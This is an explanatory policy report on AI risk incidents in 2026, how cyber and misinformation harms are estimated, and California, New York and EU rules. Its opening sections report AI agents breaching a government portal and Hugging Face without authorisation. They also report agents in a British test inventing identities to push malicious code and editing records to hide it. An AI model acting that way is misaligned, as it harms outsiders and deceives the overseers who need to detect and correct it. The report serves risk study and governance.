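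Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on September 24, called it "unacceptable" and ordered an urgent review. The government also plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI apologised four days after the announcement. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government "websites", in the plural, without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

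OpenAI missed other signs that summer. A monitoring tool alerted the company on June 27, weeks before its agents breached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Nobody tried to stop the Medicare agent, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. The case illustrates how long an AI company can go without knowing what its own agents have done, rather than an AI defying its makers. An off switch is of little use while the company doesn't know there is a problem.

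### The British test

In late July, Britain's AISI was comparing two cyber ranges when some of the agents it was testing began to act against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, says the institute had run seven models on the ranges 122 times in total. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

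In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

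These actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, but that isn't a reliable failure rate because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

This behaviour occurred partly because AISI had made it easier. It had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), compares such systems to a genie that misreads a wish. He agrees that a better prompt might have prevented this incident, but says "there's no way to do this universally".

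The genie comparison convincingly explains why the agents went outside the test, but it is less convincing for the agent that covered its tracks, because doing so suggests it had some indication that people would object. Some agents also broke out of their task even when they had the instructions needed to solve it properly.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October 1 it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

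### What the incidents leave open

The two incidents show that today's agents sometimes use unauthorised methods, including breaking into computers and deceiving people, to finish ordinary tasks. They are weaker evidence that the agents have lasting goals of their own. The Medicare agent was looking for medical statistics because someone had asked for them, and the British agents were trying to solve the challenge they were given. AISI doesn't know how far its agents understood that their actions were real.

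AISI also can't say how often agents would behave this way outside tests. OpenAI (2026) emphasises that outside evaluators had lowered its models' safeguards, so their behaviour doesn't represent ordinary public use. That is reasonable but only partly reassuring, because AI companies also run agents, such as the Medicare agent, with fewer safeguards inside their own laboratories. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now appearing earlier, while companies are still developing their models.

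Neither incident is much evidence of whether people could stop a more capable agent that was trying to keep running. AISI ended its runs within an hour, and its agents didn't try to break out of the sandbox, the environment that isolated them from the institute's other systems. For a catastrophe to happen, an agent would have to evade people who were trying to shut it down, and do serious damage in the meantime. The incidents make the early steps of that scenario more believable, but they don't establish how likely the later ones are.

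### One incident, two categories

When an agent breaks into a system without being asked, it is both a cyber incident and a control failure. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber agency, presented the Hugging Face breach as a demonstration of "advanced AI-enabled cyber exploitation techniques", while the UN's scientific panel discussed it as a warning about loss of control.

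This causes trouble for anyone who counts incidents by category:

| Incident | Cyber incident? | Control failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to break into more than 600 firewalls | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agent breaches the Medicare portal | Yes | Yes |
| Agents in AISI's test attack an open-source project | Yes, an attempt | Yes |

An official who adds up the columns will get seven incidents, although there are only four. If each incident can go in only one category, the official could report four cyber incidents and no control failures, or one cyber incident and three control failures. Depending on that choice, a minister could conclude from the same events that either cyberattacks or loss of control was the more urgent danger.

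The total also depends on what counts as one incident. AISI's test could count as one incident, as ten if each run is counted, or as 19 if each action is. The fake identities in that test would also fit under information manipulation. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, lists the Medicare breach as a single incident, number 1707, although OpenAI's apology referred to more than one website.

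The choice of category can affect who responds. A cyber agency might repair the Medicare portal and close the case, but the agent could still break into another website. An AI regulator might make OpenAI change how it trains and monitors agents, but ordinary criminals could still exploit the flaw in the portal. Haoliang Xu, a senior UN official quoted in *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, said that a person who broke into a government system would face an investigation and legal consequences. Xu wants someone to be held accountable when an agent does it too. The threat of a fine may well deter the company that runs an agent, even though the threat of prison doesn't deter the agent itself.

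Governments could avoid most of the double counting by recording each incident once, with separate entries for what happened, whether anyone intended it, and how much harm it did.

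## How are these risks put into numbers?

Even with a perfect record of past incidents, a minister could not work out from it alone how much harm to expect next year, or how much of it AI would add. Analysts usually estimate this by multiplying three numbers: how often people attempt something harmful, the share of attempts that succeed, and how much harm each success does. For several of the dangers on governments' lists, nobody knows these numbers.

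### The basic calculation

Suppose criminals attack hospitals 1,000 times a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. Expected harm is then:

1,000 × 2% × $1 million = $20 million a year

If AI doubles the number of attacks and raises the success rate to 3%, the total becomes:

2,000 × 3% × $1 million = $60 million a year

AI has added $40 million. The extra attacks alone would have added $20 million, and the higher success rate alone $10 million. The other $10 million comes from the extra attacks also succeeding more often.

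This overlap affects what a government gains by acting. Better backups that bring the success rate back to 2% would save $20 million a year, twice what the higher success rate would have added without the extra attacks. Stopping the extra attacks would save $30 million. Adding the two savings gives $50 million, which overstates the benefit of doing both because AI added only $40 million.

Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't distinguish between frequent small losses and rare large ones. Twenty attacks a year costing $1 million each have an expected harm of $20 million, and so does a 2% yearly chance of one attack costing $1 billion. Only the $1 billion attack comes near the size that California and New York treat as catastrophic.

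### SaferAI's nine scenarios

The most detailed attempt to apply this formula to AI comes from SaferAI, a French risk-management non-profit. Its December 2025 paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues), models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

The estimate starts with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. For ransomware against small companies, the baseline assumes 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attacks a year, succeed 6.4% of the time and do $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to about $102 million a year.

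They then had to connect what an AI model can do with what criminals would achieve. They used scores on two benchmarks as indicators of a model's ability. Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. They chose tasks of increasing difficulty and asked experts to imagine an AI that could solve a given task and every easier one. The experts were asked how many groups would attack if they had that AI, and how often each stage of the attack would succeed.

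The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two values. A single scenario required about 50 of these answers. The experts then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and estimated everything again.

To combine the answers, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. It did this many times, which produced a spread of possible results. The spread is wide because errors in the factors multiply, although some cancel out.

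The AI models of October 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, where the evidence is also weakest because neither benchmark tests whether a model can write a convincing email.

The nine experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. Claude also estimated the ransomware scenario, and its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total harm from the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase from Claude's. The finding about seven of the nine scenarios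 is therefore based mostly on Claude's estimates.

Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Claude's rationale was that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But its ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline's and left out some of the rare, very costly outcomes that raise the average, so part of the fall is probably an artifact of the method.

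The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and more as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline without it. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. Some experts widened their ranges when their guesses were far from the group's, but others hardly did, so a narrow range did not reliably show that an expert knew the answer.

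Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They left out defenders' responses and assumed that attackers could get round AI companies' safeguards. They also acknowledge that they did not model rare, extreme attacks separately, which is a serious gap when assessing catastrophic risk. One of the benchmarks, Cybench, has since become nearly useless as an indicator. The best model solved 55% of it when they did their work, and Anterola and colleagues report a top score of about 93% by July 2026.

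The method's main benefit is showing people exactly where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may not notice that one expects 20 new criminal groups and the other expects 200.

### How much does cybercrime already cost?

A forecast that AI will increase cybercrime by 10% means little unless we know how much cybercrime costs now. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at $20.877 billion, a rise of 26%.

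These totals cover mostly American victims, and only those who complain. In 2016, the head of the FBI's complaints centre estimated that 10–12% of victims filed a complaint. Many who do complain leave out most of the cost. Reported ransomware losses for 2025 were only $32.3 million because many victims omit downtime and repairs, according to Security Point Break (2026). That is about a tenth of what NotPetya cost the shipping company Maersk alone. The totals can also overstate losses, since the FBI froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves tried to take in the cases its recovery team handled.

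After adjusting for unreported crimes, the Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, about seven times the FBI's figure (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026).

The FBI also counted AI-related complaints for the first time, recording 22,364 in 2025 with losses of almost $893 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). That is about 4% of all reported losses. But victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, and some who can tell would have fallen for the same trick without it. The Consumer Federation's larger figure for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, probably rests on the same complaints rather than independent evidence, since it is almost exactly seven times the FBI's number.

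The most careful worldwide estimate of the cost of cybercrime is in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. The paper compares 27 estimates, which range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. It then builds its own from surveys that ask a random sample of people or companies whether they have been victims, rather than from complaints. Its estimate is $500 billion a year: $200 billion lost by individuals, $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs for organisations, and $100 billion spent on defence. The 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

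The part for organisations shows why the interval is so wide. In a British government survey, 43% of businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year. Of these, 16% had suffered real harm, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That works out at about $726 for every business in the country. To get from there to a world total, the researchers:

1. multiplied by 3, because the survey asked only about each company's worst incident;
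2. multiplied by the 1.4 million British businesses that have employees;
3. multiplied by 1.8 to include hospitals and other public bodies;
4. multiplied by about 32, because the world economy is roughly that much larger than Britain's.

The researchers acknowledge that the multiplier of 3 is a judgement. If only the worst incident cost anything, the total cost to organisations worldwide would be about $60 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks an affected business reports in a year were as costly as the worst, the total would be about $1.2 trillion.

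The largest published figures are much less reliable. In 2018 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a model whose total was $22.5 trillion, more than a fifth of the world's economic output. Lukosiute and colleagues explain that RAND's models estimate what attackers could destroy rather than what they actually destroy, and that one of them counted assets no hacker could reach, such as cornfields. Cybercrime Magazine's *The Cascading Economic Ripple Effects Of Cybercrime* (2026) repeats a forecast by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion a year by 2025. That is about a tenth of everything the world produces, which is hard to believe.

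| Estimate | Cost per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | Losses reported by victims, mostly American |
| Consumer Federation of America, 2025 | $148.2 billion | American losses, adjusted for unreported crime |
| Lukosiute and colleagues | $500 billion | Losses, clean-up and defence worldwide |
| Cybersecurity Ventures, forecast for 2025 | $10.5 trillion | Worldwide damage, very broadly defined |

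With a baseline of $500 billion, AI would need to increase cybercrime by only 0.2% to add $1 billion a year, and by 20% to add $100 billion. Nobody could detect a 0.2% rise when the true total could be $100 billion or $1 trillion. We can't even tell how much AI contributed to the 26% rise in losses reported to the FBI, because people may also have reported more of the crimes they suffered.

### What would public access to a powerful model add?

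Anterola and colleagues used the $500 billion baseline to estimate the harm from letting the public use a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They divided the baseline among ten kinds of attack. For example, they assumed that criminals make 80 million attempts a year to take over accounts by phishing, succeed 10% of the time and cause $10,000 of harm per success, for a total of $80 billion. AI would then add 20% more attempts, which would succeed 12% of the time:

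16 million × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

Across all ten kinds of attack, the added harm totals $67.9 billion a year. To keep it below $1 billion, the company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would create (1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 0.015). Exposure means the harm still possible after the company vets customers, blocks dangerous requests and protects the model from theft. Because the baseline is uncertain, so is this target, which would be about 7% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion.

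Anterola and colleagues also estimated the added harm from other ways of releasing the model. Publishing its weights would double it to $135.8 billion, while limiting access to vetted customers would cut it to $0.32 billion. No one has measured how well vetting keeps criminals out, so these adjustments are guesses, as the researchers say.

The numbers for the ten kinds of attack are also guesses, chosen to add up to $500 billion. Some are hard to reconcile with history. They imply about six successful attacks on critical infrastructure a year, costing $3 billion each, and more than one "national-scale compromise" a year, costing $10 billion each. The most expensive cyberattack on record is still NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion in 2017. These two rows contribute almost nothing to the $67.9 billion, but they show how little the breakdown depends on evidence.

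A more serious problem is that the result hardly depends on how good the model is at hacking. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in 6 of 10 attempts. A model that never completed it would still add $49.9 billion under this method, because almost three-quarters of the total comes from ordinary crimes such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware against small companies. The researchers assumed the model's effect on these crimes rather than testing it.

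Their method also leaves out a large part of the harm, because it counts the extra attacks that AI makes possible but not the greater success of attacks that would have happened anyway. In the hospital example, it would count only $30 million of the $40 million that AI adds. If existing criminals gained the same improvement as the new ones in the six most common kinds of attack, this would add about $96 billion to the estimated harm, based on the researchers' numbers, which is more than their headline figure.

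On the other hand, they left out defensive uses of AI, which also helps companies filter phishing emails and repair flaws. To test how much this could matter, they assumed that defensive AI cancels some or all of the added harm from the common crimes. If it cancels half, the total falls to $43.1 billion, and if it cancels all of it, about $18 billion remains. Even in that last case, they assumed that AI doesn't help defenders against skilled attackers, who are the most likely to use the kind of flaws that Mythos Preview has helped software companies find.

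Finally, Anterola and colleagues compared an annual total with the $1 billion in California's law, which applies to a single incident. The $19.2 billion from phishing consists of 1.92 million people or businesses losing $10,000 each, and no single case would come close to meeting the legal definition. They acknowledge this and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference point, so a company can't use the 1.5% figure to check whether it is obeying the law.

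The broadest conclusion, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, is still plausible, mainly because $1 billion would be a net increase of only 0.2% on the central baseline, or 1% on the lowest. The $67.9 billion estimate deserves much less confidence.

### What ten test runs can tell us

Estimates like these often rely on a model's success rate in a test. The most realistic tests are slow and expensive, so researchers run them only a few times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one such test, The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts. This suggests a success rate of 20%, but a model with a true rate of 10% or 40% could easily produce the same result.

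A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. For 2 successes in 10 attempts, it runs from about 3% to 56%. The interval excludes lower rates because they would produce two or more successes less than 2.5% of the time, and higher rates because they would produce two or fewer less than 2.5% of the time.

| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
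| 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| 20 of 100 | 13–29% |

This uncertainty carries over into the estimate of harm, because Anterola and colleagues used the result on The Last Ones as the success rate for AI-enabled attacks on large companies. For GPT-5.5, a success rate of 20% gives an estimate of $6 billion a year in harm from these attacks. A rate of 3% would give $0.9 billion, and 56% would give nearly $17 billion.

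Anterola and colleagues propose a simpler use of the test that doesn't depend on dollar figures: a company should add safeguards once the lower end of the interval is above zero. One success always lifts the lower end above zero, because a model with no chance of success would never succeed. The rule therefore lets a single lucky run decide the matter, which they chose it to prevent. The result depends on how many runs the testers do. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of 10 runs, but only an 8% chance of failing all of 50. They rightly want testers to fix the number of runs in advance.

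Testers also have to set a limit on computing, because a model that can work for longer can try more approaches. Researchers usually measure this limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On The Last Ones, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails ten times with 100 million tokens might therefore succeed with a billion. Without an agreed limit, a company could make its model look safe by stopping the test early.

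A fixed budget makes results comparable but not necessarily realistic, because criminals aren't bound by it. The median successful run on Britain's hardest cyber range cost only $168, so a ransomware gang could afford hundreds of longer attempts.

### Estimating a single kind of disaster

Another approach is to estimate the chance of one especially damaging event and ignore most cybercrime. Halstead and Righetti (2026) did this in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* for worms that wipe or lock data as they spread from machine to machine, such as NotPetya. They argue that the hardest part of making such a worm is finding an "elite exploit", their term for a way to take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. NotPetya's makers didn't have to find theirs, because someone had leaked it from the US National Security Agency two months earlier.

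Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records. They asked what would happen if anyone could download an AI that had no safeguards and let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The median respondent thought this would roughly triple the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. A separate calculation, which multiplied attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the likely damage, put the added harm at roughly $1–10 billion a year.

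This is far below Anterola and colleagues' $67.9 billion, but the two figures don't conflict, because worms are only one kind of attack. The worm estimate is more relevant to a government worried about catastrophes, because it concerns single events large enough to be catastrophic. Halstead and Righetti think a worst-case version of NotPetya could have done about $100 billion of damage.

Their survey was small, with 17 to 21 people in each round. The median expert expected AI to reach the required level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative and find it hard to rule out that Mythos Preview would already reach that level without its safeguards. But the survey asked about harm and timing separately, so a mistaken date doesn't make the estimate of harm wrong.

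Past events can also show how far a scenario exceeds anything on record. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a study by Matthew van der Merwe of a catastrophic attack on the American power grid, which would leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused. Such an attack is still possible, but no one can estimate its probability by extending the trend of past blackouts.

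### When there is almost no history

The formula is even harder to apply to biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply it but declined to give a figure, because attacks are so rare and no accepted test covers the whole process of making and using a weapon. Suppose AI triples the chance of an attack that would kill a million people. If the chance was 1 in 10,000 a year, AI adds 200 expected deaths a year. If it was 1 in 100, AI adds 20,000. The tests described so far could at best measure how much AI multiplies the chance of an attack, but the number of expected deaths depends just as much on the starting probability.

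Loss of control has the same problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, notes the lack of relevant historical data and warns against settling too early on a simplified score, since one risk may consist of many interacting scenarios. An AI agent might steal money, copy itself or disable a safety system, and each could make the others easier. If analysts estimate each separately and add up the results, they will miss the cases in which one leads to another.

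People agree on how to count the worst harm from a pandemic or a rogue AI system, because a death counts the same whatever caused it.

### Why misinformation resists the formula

Murray and colleagues intend their general method to cover harmful manipulation as well as cyberattacks, but have applied it in detail only to cyberattacks. All three numbers in the formula are problematic for political misinformation.

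It isn't clear what counts as an attempt. A propagandist who has AI write a thousand versions of one article may have made one attempt, a thousand, or as many attempts as there are readers. If one version goes viral, the success rate is 100% if the whole campaign counts as one attempt, but 0.1% if each version counts separately. This ambiguity is a problem because analysts have no standard definition.

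There is also no agreed unit of harm. Researchers can measure how far a chatbot moves people's opinions, and even how many votes that might change. But turning votes into harm requires deciding how much worse one winner would be than the other, which a government can't do in an official estimate without taking sides. It could instead treat any deception of voters as harmful, whoever benefits, but it would then need to decide how many deceived voters are as bad as one hospital closed for a week.

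The harm from election misinformation doesn't grow steadily with the number of people deceived. Changing 10,000 votes would reverse the result if the winner led by 5,000, but not if the winner led by a million. A campaign's expected harm therefore depends on how close the election is, which the propagandist doesn't control and analysts may not know until afterwards.

Measuring the harm AI adds also requires a baseline, the harm that would happen without AI. The estimate for cybercrime is uncertain by a factor of ten, but political misinformation has no comparable estimate, even though politicians, newspapers and neighbours misled people long before chatbots existed. Without that baseline, a claim that AI makes misinformation 20% worse can't be converted into an amount of harm.

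The hardest part of measuring these risks is establishing what caused the harm. Technicians can usually trace a hospital's locked records to a ransomware attack, but people who agree with propaganda may have held the same view before they saw it. An experiment can test whether a single message changed people's minds, but not whether years of messages from many sources did.

These objections are much weaker when deception costs people money. For a fraud that uses a cloned voice, an analyst can measure the number of calls, the share of people who pay and the amount they lose. Losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints average about $40,000 each. An analyst could estimate the cost of a bank run started by a false rumour in a similar way, though with much more guesswork. Some of the harm from misinformation can therefore be measured, but not most of its effects on politics and trust.

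Officials who add up only the effects they can measure implicitly value the rest at zero. They could instead report the rest separately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites an international standard under which risks should be on comparable scales but need not share a single value. For misinformation, a government might publish the number of people a campaign reached, how far similar messages moved opinions in experiments, and how many people avoided a hospital because of a false story. A minister would still have to decide how much these matter compared with $1 billion of ransomware damage, but everyone would see that the decision was a judgement.

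### What risk surveys and incident databases measure

Political misinformation has no dollar figure, so people often compare it with other dangers by citing surveys. The best known comes from the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. For the survey, people in business, government, universities and civil society rate the severity of about thirty global risks. In the latest edition, from January 2026, more than 1,300 respondents ranked misinformation and disinformation second over the next two years, and cyber insecurity sixth. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked thirtieth over two years but fifth over ten.

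The ranking is nearly the reverse of governments' recent joint texts, which mention cyberattacks but usually not disinformation. It is good evidence that influential people remain worried about misinformation, but poor evidence that misinformation does more harm than hacking, because most respondents don't study either subject and they read the same headlines as everyone else. A ranking also doesn't show the gaps between scores, so the second risk may have scored far above the sixth or barely above it.

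The survey doesn't isolate AI either. Respondents rated misinformation from every source, including lies that politicians write without AI. Many may also have scored it highly because it makes other problems, such as wars and epidemics, harder to manage. That is a reasonable view, but it means the harm from misinformation overlaps with the harm from those other risks, so adding the scores together would count some harm twice.

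Incident databases seem more objective because they record things that happened. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses such records to argue that AI risks are becoming recurring real-world harms, citing the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The records support that claim, since even a few well-documented cases show that a kind of harm is possible.

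Incident databases are much less useful for measuring how common a harm is or whether it is growing. The OECD's monitor finds incidents through news reports, so its count depends on what journalists cover. If reported incidents double while the number of AI users also doubles, the risk per user may not have changed. The count also gives a harmless prank the same weight as an attack that closes a hospital, unless someone records the severity of each.

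News coverage probably distorts the comparison between misinformation and cyberattacks in particular. A deepfake of a president is meant to be seen and is easy to write about, while a company that has paid a ransom has good reason not to disclose it. A database could therefore contain more deepfakes than AI-enabled break-ins even if the break-ins were more common and did more damage.

Incident records can still help estimate parts of the formula, especially the harm per successful attempt. A hundred well-documented frauds with cloned voices would show roughly how much victims lose, but not how many attempts failed.

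## What do laws and company rules require?

Nobody can estimate most of these harms precisely, but rules still need a threshold for when they apply. California and New York define a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and dollar losses. AI companies mostly watch for particular abilities in their models, such as finding unknown software flaws without human help. The European Union tells companies which risks to assess but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. It also requires them to consider manipulation, which the two states leave out.

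### What counts in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share a definition of catastrophic risk, and the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is only half of it. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing something on a short list, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
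- committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers cyberattacks only when they lack "meaningful" human oversight, which leaves a surprising gap. If a ransomware gang uses a model to shut down forty hospitals and eighty patients die, the definition doesn't apply as long as the gang supervised the attack. Yet it does apply when a terrorist makes a nerve agent with a chatbot's expert help, even if a person was in charge throughout. The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 would be hard to classify, because people made only a few important decisions in each attack and a court would have to decide whether that was "meaningful" oversight.

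### Could a disinformation campaign qualify?

Almost no disinformation campaign would meet this definition. If an office runs a thousand fake nurse accounts on social media, the campaign falls outside the definition whatever harm follows, because propaganda isn't on the list. If a forged report of an attack starts a war, that also falls outside the definition, provided people directed the AI that made the report. If an unsupervised AI made it, a lawyer could argue that the result was murder or an escape from control, but that would stretch the wording.

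Fraud is the main exception, because theft includes "theft by false pretense". A scam run by unsupervised AI using cloned voices would qualify if it tricked people out of more than $1 billion in a single incident. The average loss in the FBI's AI-related complaints is about $40,000, so the scam would need about 25,000 victims, and a court would have to treat them all as one incident. A bank run started by a false rumour is less likely to qualify, because spreading a rumour isn't theft and both laws exclude falls in share prices.

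Lawmakers had good reasons to leave political disinformation out. Its effect on votes can't be measured in deaths or property damage, and American courts protect political speech strongly. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against election deepfakes on free-speech grounds. The drawback is that neither state requires AI companies to look for large-scale manipulation, although those companies, unlike regulators, can see how people use their models.

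### Duties and fines

Neither state bans dangerous models. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* puts the number of such companies at roughly five to eight. Each must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds and what it does when a model reaches one, and then follow it;
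- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents.

The company's own framework therefore determines what happens when a model crosses a threshold. If the framework promises little, the company has few obligations under it. The company can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

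California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. An analysis by the California Legislature records that lawmakers cut the bill's maximum fine from $10 million and removed assessments of internal use from what companies must disclose publicly. An earlier draft, analysed by the California State Assembly, set a higher bar of 100 deaths or serious injuries but would have required outside audits from 2030. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed doesn't require these audits. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

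New York is slightly tougher than California. The New York State Senate's text allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which large developers will pay for. A developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

These deadlines may matter less than they appear to, because the laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. An incident counts only if someone was hurt, a catastrophe happened, or a model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI told the Australian authorities about the Medicare breach 29 days after its security team recorded it. California's 15-day deadline probably didn't apply, since nobody was injured and the agent isn't known to have deceived OpenAI.

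It is less clear whether California's reporting rule covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that its models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them". But this happened during a test of hacking ability, and the law exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI's critics could reply that the test was designed to provoke hacking, not an escape. Still, two of the most alarming incidents of 2026 may have fallen outside the rule.

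### The European Union's longer list

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The code singles out four risks, which Murray and colleagues list as CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations, or people who make high-stakes decisions, believe or do. The fake nurses and the forged military report could both fall under it.

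Signatories have to write a safety framework, report to the EU's AI Office on each model, and decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI (2026), for example, published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet both Californian and European rules. OpenAI still decides how much remaining risk is too high, and if a model exceeds that level, it adds safeguards or doesn't release the model. Every six months it also considers whether to update its reports on its most capable models.

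EU fines can be much larger than those in the United States. A company with $10 billion in worldwide revenue could owe $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since January 2026 | No, starts January 1, 2027 | Yes: duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
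| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2–15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Covers political manipulation? | No | No | Yes |

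New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

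### Where AI companies draw the line on hacking

Most leading AI companies have published their own rules, partly because they promised to at the Seoul summit. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR review of 12 company policies. Nine of the policies included capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development. The policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ greatly on cyberattacks.

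OpenAI has two thresholds for a model's cyber capabilities. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating entire attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

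Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has one threshold, which a model reaches if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

Anthropic had no cyber threshold in the February 2026 version of its policy. It had acknowledged in an earlier version that automated cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but it left the threshold undecided and then dropped the category in the new version. Still, two months later Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, and it covers cyberattacks in a separate document written for California's law. But an outsider reading the main policy can't tell what would make Anthropic withhold the next model.

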